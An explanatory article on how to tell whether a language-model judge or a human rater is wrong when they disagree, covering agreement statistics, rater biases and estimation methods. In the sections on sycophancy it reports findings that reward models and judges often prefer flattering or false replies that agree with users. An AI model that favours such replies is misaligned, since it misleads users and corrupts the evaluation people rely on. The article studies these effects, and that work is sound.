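# When a Language-Model Judge Disagrees with Human Raters: Telling Judge Error from Rater Error

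## What does it mean for a human rater to be wrong?

A language-model judge is a language model that scores another model's answer or picks the better of two. Developers use judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. They usually decide whether to trust a judge by checking how often its labels match those of human raters, who do the same task by hand. In doing so, they assume the raters are right, but raters make mistakes too. When a judge and a rater disagree, someone has to work out which of them is wrong, if either is.

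Suppose a user asks how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One answer reads "I think 19, but the endpoints are worth checking." Another shows neat algebra for two cases and gives the total as exactly 20. A rater in a hurry picks the confident second answer, while the judge picks the first. The rater is wrong, because the inequality holds for the integers from −14 to 4, and there are 19 of them. An evaluation that treats the rater's choice as the truth will still record an error by the judge.

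*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a few standard ways that judges work. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names a winner or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, from 1 to 10 in the paper's prompt. Either form can include a reference solution. The paper's pairwise prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but doesn't specify how much each should count.

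A "human rater" may be a crowd rater without special training or an expert who knows the subject. Zheng and colleagues counted their 58 labelers as experts because most were graduate students. Their study also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where unpaid visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. *JUDGE'S VERDICT* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used professionals with degrees and relevant domain knowledge, who had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before they rated the real items. The kind of rater affects how much a model's agreement with "humans" means. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human labels on 20 datasets. On graded scales, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface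 features that models also pick up, but they call this speculative.

### Computing agreement

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters, or a judge and a rater, give the same label. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an evaluation of question answering about statutes, for example, a judge marked GPT-4o's answers correct or incorrect. Human raters marked the same answers while able to see the official answer and the relevant legal documents.

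| | Raters: correct | Raters: incorrect | Judge's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Raters' total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Adding the two cells where the labels match gives an agreement rate of 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. The other 11.7% are disputed items, where the judge's label differs from the human label.

Some of the agreement would arise by luck, since both parties call most answers correct. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the judge and the raters kept their overall proportions but assigned labels at random, they would both say "correct" on 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447 of items and both say "incorrect" on 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106, for a chance agreement of 0.553. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

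κ = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.74

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. Two of the paper's authors rated outputs independently and reached a kappa of 0.88.

The table shows the direction of the disagreements, which kappa does not. Cases where the judge failed an answer that the raters passed were twelve times as common as the reverse. According to *Beyond Case Law*, the judge may fail answers that are factually consistent but underspecified, which a human would pass. Whether that strictness is a mistake depends on what "correct" ought to mean, which can't be determined from the numbers in the table.

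### How agreement became the test

The earliest studies of language-model judges used a test from older research on automatic text evaluation. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), researchers ran judges on benchmarks that already had human scores, such as the summarization benchmark SummEval, and reported how closely the judges' scores correlated with the human ones. They took a high correlation as a reason to trust the judge.

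Zheng and colleagues applied the same logic to open-ended conversation. Most of their questions had no reference answer, so no simple program could mark the replies. They also wanted to measure human preference itself, and agreement with people is close to a direct measure of success at that. For questions with a right answer, agreement is only a proxy for correctness. Their benchmark, MT-bench, included both kinds of question among its 80, which covered eight categories, from writing and roleplay to math and coding.

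With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the first-turn figures fell to 66% and 63%. A judge can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other by siding with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters.

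In the same study, when a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They saw an argument for only one side, so we can't treat the 34% as the rate of rater error.

Agreement with human raters is still the usual test of a judge. Han and colleagues ran 54 models as judges on 1,994 items, each labeled by three experts. They required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, then compared each judge's kappa with the 0.801 that the experts reached among themselves. Comparing kappa helps detect judges that are uniformly harsh. In their illustration, a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Twenty-seven models reached the top tier. Four of those agreed with the experts unusually closely,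 and Han and colleagues leave open whether this reflects greater reliability or an oversimplified reading of complex cases.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) validated the judge for *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of harmful social behavior in chatbots, in much the same way. On 90 responses, the judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while the humans agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). They concluded that the judge was about as consistent with people as people are with each other.

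Under this test, disputed items usually count against the judge. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge matched 86.4% of the original human labels for hate speech, and the paper describes the labeling error as noise that comes with using a judge. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports that two judges jointly accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that humans had rejected, and calls this leniency. Both interpretations may well be right, but errors in some of the human labels could produce the same percentages.

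Several researchers have objected to the test on these grounds. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may look aligned simply because similar biases affect both. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who work on labeling teams. They mainly argue that annotators can agree perfectly while all misreading the concept in the same way. Some interviewees knew this but still sought high agreement because they felt others wouldn't accept their labels as valid without it.

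### Four causes of disagreement

A judge and a rater can disagree because the rater erred, the judge erred, they read the instructions differently, or they apply different values. Each cause leaves somewhat different evidence.

Rater error is easiest to find when it is random, meaning that it falls either way and averages out over many raters. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed blamed fatigue and shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment from its keywords. Asking the same rater again later often exposes a random slip, because the answer changes. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found such repeat measurements in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large computational linguistics archive. Systematic error is harder to find because most raters make it in the same direction, so adding raters does not remove it. A rater misled by tidy algebra today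 will probably be misled again next week, as will most of their colleagues. The same would be true of raters who like flattery. Exposing such errors takes evidence from outside the pool of raters, such as a count of the integers.

Evidence of judge error can come from the judge alone. Swapping the order of two answers should not change the verdict, but GPT-4 was consistent on only 65% of the pairs in a test that Zheng and colleagues built from very similar answers. In the same study, GPT-4 correctly gave $280 when asked for the total price of some books, but when judging two other answers it redid the sum wrongly and endorsed $295. The integer question above also comes from this study, but there the judge made the mistake. GPT-4 copied the working of the answer that gave 20 and declared it correct. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models rarely slip on arithmetic this simple, but newer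 judges still make less obvious errors. In *CulturalRiddles*, individual judges rejected 25–29% of answers that were valid but different from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that humans had labeled simply correct.

If the instructions are the problem, disagreements tend to cluster around one rule and go in the same direction. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compares a judge with a human on 521 fields of bibliographic entries, using the same decision procedure for both. They disagreed on 102 fields, and in 44 of those the judge gave the harshest label where the human gave a partial match. One source of disagreement was the entry type, where the human counted related types as partial matches and the judge did not. One way to test whether the rule is at fault is to reword it and see whether the disagreements go away.

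The line between rater error and ambiguity is not always clear. Harvey and colleagues use "error" for cases where an annotator does not follow the instructions, and "ambiguity" for cases where the instructions do not determine a label. A rubric can also suit one judge better than another. Huang and colleagues revised their rubric until Claude-Opus-4.6's verdicts matched their own reading. With the same rubric, GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of responses for tactics that prolong a conversation, while Claude-Opus-4.6 flagged 49.3%.

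Raters can accept the same facts and read the task the same way but still disagree because they value different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of human comparisons in which raters split on 39% and 24% of pairs. They examined samples of these splits by hand and traced 38% and 44% of them at least partly to the length of the answers, and only 14% and 24% to errors in the answers. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. A rater who wants the short reply and one who wants the long reply can both be right about what they want, and would probably choose the same way if asked again. These splits are among people, so the percentages may not apply to disagreements between people and a judge, but the causes plausibly do.

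*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts disagreement that stems from personal beliefs as signal, and disagreement that stems from mistakes or unclear guidelines as noise. The usual way of validating a judge loses this distinction. As *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out, it reduces the human ratings to one label per item even where several ratings are defensible, so a judge can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

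It is not always clear whether the judge or the raters are wrong. In a second study, Huang and colleagues measured agreement on whether a chatbot's reply contained unwarranted flattery. Pairs of humans agreed on 90% of the 20 responses, while the main judge agreed with the humans only 70% of the time. Huang and colleagues reasonably infer that this judgment is hard to automate, but two raters who both enjoy praise, and so fail to flag it, would produce the same pattern. Collecting more labels from similar raters would not show which explanation is right.

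### Three references for a label

Calling a rater wrong requires a reference to compare the rater's label with. The easiest reference to get is other people's labels, often combined by majority vote. This comparison shows only whether a rater is unusual. If eight out of ten raters choose the confident answer of 20, a majority vote counts the two careful raters as mistaken.

A gold label is a label that an evaluation treats as true, usually because careful experts supplied it. Experts with time to work through the problem should catch the miscounted integers, but they can still be wrong. Two researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues also stressed that gold labels will systematically miss problems if they don't represent the underlying concept.

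A verified outcome settles whether an answer is correct without relying on anyone's opinion. For example, a program passes its tests, a proof passes a checker, or someone lists the integers from −14 to 4. *JudgeBench* (2024) scores judges on difficult pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. GPT-4o, with a widely used judging prompt, picked the correct answer 56.57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The pairs were chosen to be hard and the model is old, so the figure is a poor guide to today's judges, but it shows that a judge can agree well with people and still do badly at picking the correct answer. The necklace question has no outcome that can be verified in this way.

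The choice of reference matters beyond leaderboards. Chehbouni and colleagues note that developers also use judges to label data and to supply feedback or rewards while another model trains. A judge used this way acts as a value specifier, meaning that it provides an AI system with a usable specification of which outcomes people value. Overruling a rater on the number of integers gives them what they presumably wanted, a correct answer, but overruling a rater who prefers the short reply about necklaces replaces their preference with another. Both cases are counted as one disagreement in the agreement rate.

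## What mistakes do human raters make?

Adding raters helps when their mistakes are random, but not when the same misleading answer fools most of them. Suppose five raters each independently have an 80% chance of picking the better of two answers. Their majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. But if one answer is so misleading that each rater has a 70% chance of falling for it, the majority will be wrong about 84% of the time. Most of the mistakes researchers have studied closely are systematic, like this one, although carelessness is partly random.

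### Missed factual errors

Checking a fact takes more effort than noticing that a text reads well, so raters who look for shortcuts tend to judge the writing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much this matters. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowd raters marked whether each text had any of ten types of error:

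- harmful or offensive content
- mistakes in grammar or spelling
- overstepping a chatbot's role, for example by giving opinions as if it were a person
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions about format or length
- going off topic
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request, which the paper calls inconsistency
- self-contradiction

A separate group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors:

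score = baseline − (w₁ × error₁ + … + w₁₀ × error₁₀)

Each weight w is the number of points by which an error lowers the score. The weights come from a Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Four types of error had zero weight, but they were also the rarest, so we can't tell how much raters mind them.

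A low weight could mean that raters don't mind factual errors or that they don't notice them. A follow-up experiment suggests that they often don't notice. Crowd raters, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary model outputs. The researchers checked a sample themselves and found errors in 20.3%. If the crowd missed most factual errors, many of the unmarked texts also contained them, and the regression would underestimate how much an error lowers a rating.

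Hosking and colleagues call their own labels "expert" annotations, but concede that they are not strictly unbiased. They knew what they were testing, and outside experts might have been less strict. The models also date from 2023, so the 20.3% is a poor guide to how often today's models are wrong. Still, other evidence makes the direction of the mistake plausible. Hosking and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues' study of programming questions, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

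Models can miss the same flaws. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one that agreed convincingly with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

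Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on the same misconceptions. A reward model is trained on comparisons to predict which answer people prefer, and developers use its scores to train another model. Claude 2's reward model scored the false reply higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions, and 95% of the time across all the misconceptions when the correction came without an explanation. The false replies were unusually persuasive, since the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The crowd workers seem to have been convinced by the false argument rather than flattered by it, since they were not the users who held the misconceptions.

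### Trust in confident wording

The follow-up experiment by Hosking and colleagues was mainly about tone. They added instructions to the models' prompts and hid them from the raters. One told the model to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, and another told it to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Two more asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for complex and technical language. Crowd raters marked errors in 1,500 outputs. Because an instruction might change the true number of errors as well as the tone, the authors labeled 300 examples for each error type as an estimate of the truth. Leaving out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common, these were the rates of factual errors:

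| Tone of the output | Crowd raters | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the crowd marked fewer errors but the authors found more. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, which may be why they had the lowest error rate. The 300 examples cover five versions of the prompt, so each of the authors' figures is based on at most about 60 outputs, and the rise in the error rate they found, from 20.3% to 24.6%, amounts to two or three outputs. The stronger result is the gap between the crowd and the authors, which grows from about 5 points for cautious outputs to 22 for assertive ones. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowd reported.

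Another group of raters scored how assertive and how complex each output was. Assertiveness correlated with the overall quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Different people gave the two kinds of score, so one rater's general liking for a text can't explain the link. But good answers may sound more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues say they can't determine the direction of causation.

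Raters may not punish caution itself. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Lee and colleagues later found that language-model judges penalize expressions of uncertainty while humans do not. This is compatible with the earlier finding that raters caught fewer errors in assertive text. Hosking and colleagues changed the whole tone of an answer, which could affect how many errors raters caught even if a phrase like "I think" doesn't lower an answer's score by itself. Misplaced trust in confident text is a systematic error, since the same wording misleads many people. Judges appear to have a related bias, and they may be worse than people on hedging. In the example about counting integers, a judge might take points off "I think 19" just for the hedge.

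### General impressions that color specific ratings

To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that the same model had written for a different request. Raters gave these a lower overall score than the matching response more than 97% of the time. They correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. An article about the wrong subject can still be accurate, and the instructions had asked raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of a response and let it influence their answers to every other question, which psychologists call a halo effect.

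Specific questions also influence the overall score. Raters who checked for the listed errors before scoring overall quality gave scores that tracked those errors more closely than did raters who had never seen the list. A developer who changes the questionnaire therefore changes the human scores that the judge has to match, even if the raters and answers stay the same.

Raters' expectations can shape their impression of a model before they read its answers. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) presented models to participants under different framings and found that their evaluations reflected expectations more than performance. Such errors are systematic when raters share an expectation, for example about a famous brand. The study also used a language-model judge to score what participants produced, but the judge's scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with those of three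 human raters who didn't know the framing. The judge would therefore be unreliable for deciding which participants had misjudged their model.

Judges can also be swayed by what they read about an answer. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on answers with an added remark about their source or popularity, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. The remarks changed the judges' scores even though the answers stayed the same, and negative remarks lowered scores more than positive ones raised them.

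### Liking for flattery

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. Sharma and colleagues tested whether human raters prefer it, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two replies. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. No feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favored more truthful replies.

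That result does not distinguish between agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its grades matched the majority of three human labelers on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

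| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of raters' apparent preference for agreement is a preference for replies that agree with people who are right, which isn't a mistake. Chatbot Arena is the exception in this table. Its voters were real users comparing replies to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's crowd workers chose as if they had written the requests. People may be more forgiving of flattery when it is directed at them, but the datasets also differ in their questions and models, so this comparison can't establish that.

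Controlled experiments give better evidence. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read one reply. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality. Those who received sycophantic replies also trusted the model more, became surer that they were in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship.

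In one of the experiments, varying the warmth of the reply separately had no significant effect on rated quality, so the preference does seem to be about agreement. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective," "fair" or "honest" when the models were only echoing the user's views, which is a mistake about the reply even if enjoying support is a matter of taste. The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so part of the effect could be a dislike of criticism.

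Other studies suggest that much of this comes from a dislike of criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four styles of GPT-5.4-mini: objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic and default. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one, and were least satisfied with the objective version.

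But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default, perhaps because the default already agreed with users' stated views at least 70% of the time. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people objected to the disagreement or to the way the objective version expressed it. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit when participants rated replies to personal and work conflicts. They rated neutral or affirming replies higher than critical ones, but ratings fell when the replies became openly sycophantic.

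People can also recognize sycophancy when a questionnaire asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. Noticing sycophancy may not put people off, however. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Asking only which system they preferred would not have shown that difference.

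Judges seem to choose flattering answers more often than disinterested raters do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They showed the same pairs of answers to people and to three judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while the majority of three human raters chose it about 50% of the time. These raters were reading replies to someone else's opinion, which may explain why they showed no preference. The judges are more than a year old, and newer ones may differ. Still, if a judge and a disinterested rater disagree about a flattering reply, this result is some reason to suspect the judge.

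Raters who assess replies to themselves have a systematic bias toward flattery, because nearly all of them can be flattered by the reply they get. Collecting more votes from users about their own conversations won't remove this bias, but asking people outside the conversation might.

### Length and citations

In the data from Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Some people want more detail, as in the question about necklaces, so preferring the longer answer is a mistake only if the extra words add nothing, in which case the error is systematic.

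Judges also favor longer answers, probably more than people do. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' scores rose with length on every quality dimension it measured. When Bharadwaj and colleagues padded answers with redundant phrases, the three judges' choices differed widely from those of human raters. The gap was similarly large for vague answers, which made many broad claims and few specific ones. Xu and colleagues found that adding a few explanatory phrases did not change how people rated an answer's quality.

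*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though its raters scored verbosity, not quality. The judges' scores correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters on the same responses. The human raters were presumably giving more weight to whether the words were needed. So when a judge prefers a padded answer and a rater prefers the short one, the judge's known bias toward length is a good first thing to check.

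It is less clear whether people and model judges share a weakness for citations. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for several biases, including a preference for answers with references, whether or not they are correct. The evidence for people is thinner. *Faithful or Fabricated?* describes a comparison of human and model judges by Chen and colleagues that exposed weaknesses to authoritative references, attractive formatting and unnoticed misinformation. A rater who doesn't open a reference can judge it by little except its appearance, so a shared error is plausible. Checking whether the cited source exists and supports the claim would catch this error in both people and models.

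### Careless reading and working conditions

The simplest kind of carelessness is random. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, describe a worker who answers honestly with some probability p and otherwise gives an uninformative answer. If honest answers to a two-way choice are right with probability a, and the rest are coin flips, the worker's accuracy is:

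accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × 0.5

A worker who would otherwise be right 90% of the time but guesses on a fifth of the items is right 82% of the time overall. These errors cancel out over many workers unless the careless ones all use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer.

The usual attention checks catch only the worst carelessness. Nearly all of the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study noticed when a response answered the wrong question, but a rater who notices that may still miss a wrong date. The study's pay rates suggest that raters had little time to look anything up. They earned £0.30 for scoring the overall quality of a pair of outputs and £0.60 for checking a pair for up to ten types of error, which came to a median of more than £13 an hour. A typical rater therefore spent less than a minute and a half scoring a pair, or less than three minutes checking one for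 errors.

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with better incentives, but they didn't vary the pay or the time, so their results can't show how many errors a slower pace would prevent. Workers could also take part up to 200 times, which may have tired them, but the study didn't measure fatigue. Raters' access to information also affects their errors. Sharma and colleagues kept their raters off the internet to learn how well people can supervise answers outside their expertise. Other projects may impose the same limits just to save money.

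Language-model judges are unlikely to share the mistakes raters make when tired, so those mistakes should mostly lower the agreement rate. Mistakes raters make when they hurry and rely on length or tone are harder to detect, because judges respond to those features too.

### Machine-written labels

Some "human" labels come partly from a machine. A crowd worker paid by the task can paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer. Zhang, Pang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, which reported that as many as 40% of workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models in a summarization task. The figure is old and doesn't show how many workers use them when choosing between two answers, though copying a choice is even easier than copying a summary.

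It is also harder to detect, because a label such as "A" or "toxic" has no writing style for software that detects machine-written text to analyze. Zhang, Pang and colleagues therefore look for information in a worker's labels that a language model would not have supplied. The person running the task first gets labels for the same items from a popular model. Suppose the model labels 100 comments as toxic, and careful human raters agree with each other that 30 of them are not. Two of these raters will always give matching labels to the same comment. If we compare their labels for two different comments chosen at random, they will match only about 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The 42-point difference is evidence that the raters are responding to something in the comments that the model missed.

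When workers copy the model, they label all 100 comments as toxic. Their labels match just as often on different comments as on the same one, so their score is zero. The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets of subjective labels, using five types of language model and simulated cheaters. Their method was the most robust of those they compared when a crowd mixed honest workers with ones who guessed or copied. It can fail when a worker reads the item carefully and then decides whether to use the model's answer. It also depends on how well the chosen model's labels represent those from the models workers use, since labels from separate runs can share patterns that the method doesn't remove.

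A label that a worker copies from a chatbot is not independent evidence about the judge, even if it is correct. Zhang, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's labels may sometimes be more accurate than a person's. But if the chatbot and the judge make the same mistake, the evaluation counts it as agreement with a human. Suppose a judge agrees with real human labels 70% of the time and with a chatbot's labels 95% of the time. If a fifth of the "human" labels come from that chatbot, the measured agreement rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75%, five points higher than the judge's agreement with real people.

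## What can agreement rates alone show?

An agreement rate depends on how often the raters are right, how often the judge is right, and how often they make the same mistake. Many combinations of these produce the same rate, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether a disagreement comes from the judge's error or the raters'.

### Who is probably wrong in a dispute

Suppose one of two answers is better. A rater picks it with probability h, and the judge picks it with probability j. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

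agreement = h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j)

On a disputed item, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the rater is the one who is wrong is:

P(rater wrong, given disagreement) = j(1 − h) / [j(1 − h) + h(1 − j)]

For example, suppose the rater is right 70% of the time and the judge 80%. Out of 100 items, both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 6. Only the rater is wrong on 24, and only the judge is wrong on 14. They disagree on those last 38 items, and the rater is wrong on 63% of them. Treating the rater's labels as the truth would count all 38 as judge errors and put the judge's accuracy at 62%.

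When the judge and the rater disagree, the rater is more likely to be wrong exactly when j is greater than h. Each dispute has one right label and one wrong label, so whichever of the two is more accurate overall must be right in more of the disputes. This holds even if their errors are not independent, since independence affects only the size of that majority.

This applies to disputes on average, so a judge that is more accurate overall could still be wrong in most disputes about padded answers, where judges seem to be more biased than people.

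### A ceiling on agreement

Rearranging the agreement formula shows how much a better judge can gain:

agreement = (1 − h) + j × (2h − 1)

If raters are right 75% of the time, the agreement rate becomes 0.25 + 0.5 × j, where j is the judge's accuracy. A perfect judge would agree with them only 75% of the time, because it would disagree with all their mistakes. Raising the judge's accuracy by ten points raises agreement by only five. On a test of 100 items, the margin of error for the agreement rate is about nine points either way, so an improvement from 80% to 90% accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

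A judge can agree with the raters more often than a perfect judge would only by sharing some of their mistakes. Suppose the raters are wrong on 25 of 100 items, so a perfect judge would agree with them on 75. Another judge is right on those 75 items but repeats 20 of the raters' 25 mistakes. It agrees with them on 95 items and is right on 80, so it would score 20 points higher than the perfect judge on agreement. It is also right on the five items where it disagrees with the raters, which the evaluation would record as its only errors.

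### The same agreement rate from different accuracies

When errors are independent, another way to write the formula is:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2h − 1) × (2j − 1)

An agreement rate fixes the product on the right but not the two numbers in it. All of these combinations give 70% agreement:

| Rater accuracy | Judge accuracy | Disputes in which the rater is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 100% |
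| 75% | 90% | 75% |
| 82% | 82% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% | 25% |
| 100% | 70% | 0% |

Labeling more items would give a more precise agreement rate, but it wouldn't help to choose between the rows.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) describe the same problem with real labels in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They point out that comparing a model's labels with human labels cannot show whether a disagreement comes from the model's error, a human's error or a text that supports more than one reading. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen models and the three authors labeled the texts separately, using the same written instructions.

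Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and corrects for chance, as kappa does, but works for any number of raters. In the seven studies where the authors agreed with each other most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the authors' alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. These models therefore agreed with the authors about as well as the authors agreed with each other. The 165 crowd workers who labeled some of the texts agreed with the authors less than the models did.

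The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched one author's label 89% of the time when the other two authors agreed with each other, but only 66% of the time when they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of this to ambiguity. They have direct evidence for one task, where clearer instructions raised alpha among the authors from about 0.27 to 0.64 and also brought most of the recent models closer to the authors.

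The evidence for the other tasks is weaker, because careful readers can disagree about a text because it is hard, not because it is ambiguous. If a text misled all three authors in the same way, they would agree and it would look clear. So the pattern of disagreement can help find difficult items, but it can't show which label is right.

### Adding a third party

With three parties whose errors are independent, agreement rates are enough to work out everyone's accuracy. Call the judge party 1 and two raters parties 2 and 3, and let m stand for 2 × agreement − 1. Each pair gives one equation:

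m12 = (2j − 1) × (2h₂ − 1)

m13 = (2j − 1) × (2h₃ − 1)

m23 = (2h₂ − 1) × (2h₃ − 1)

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third removes the raters' accuracies:

2j − 1 = √(m12 × m13 / m23)

Taking the positive root assumes that the judge does better than chance. Suppose the judge agrees with each rater on 70% of items, and the raters agree with each other on 62.5%. Then m12 and m13 are 0.40, m23 is 0.25, and 2j − 1 is √(0.16 / 0.25) = 0.8. Without knowing the right answer to any item, we can infer that the judge is right 90% of the time and each rater 75%. These accuracies match the second row of the table, where the rater is wrong in three-quarters of the disputes.

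In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a more general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It allows for raters who make one kind of mistake more than another, such as passing bad answers more often than they fail good ones. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

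Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) shows how to estimate error rates with only two parties if there are also two groups of items. In their medical setting, two tests are applied to two populations, one with more of the disease. For a judge and a rater, the groups could be two batches of answers with different shares of correct ones. Each batch supplies three independent frequencies, making six in total, which matches the number of unknowns: two error rates for each party and the share of correct answers in each batch. But the method requires each party to have the same error rates in both batches, which is doubtful if one batch is harder to judge.

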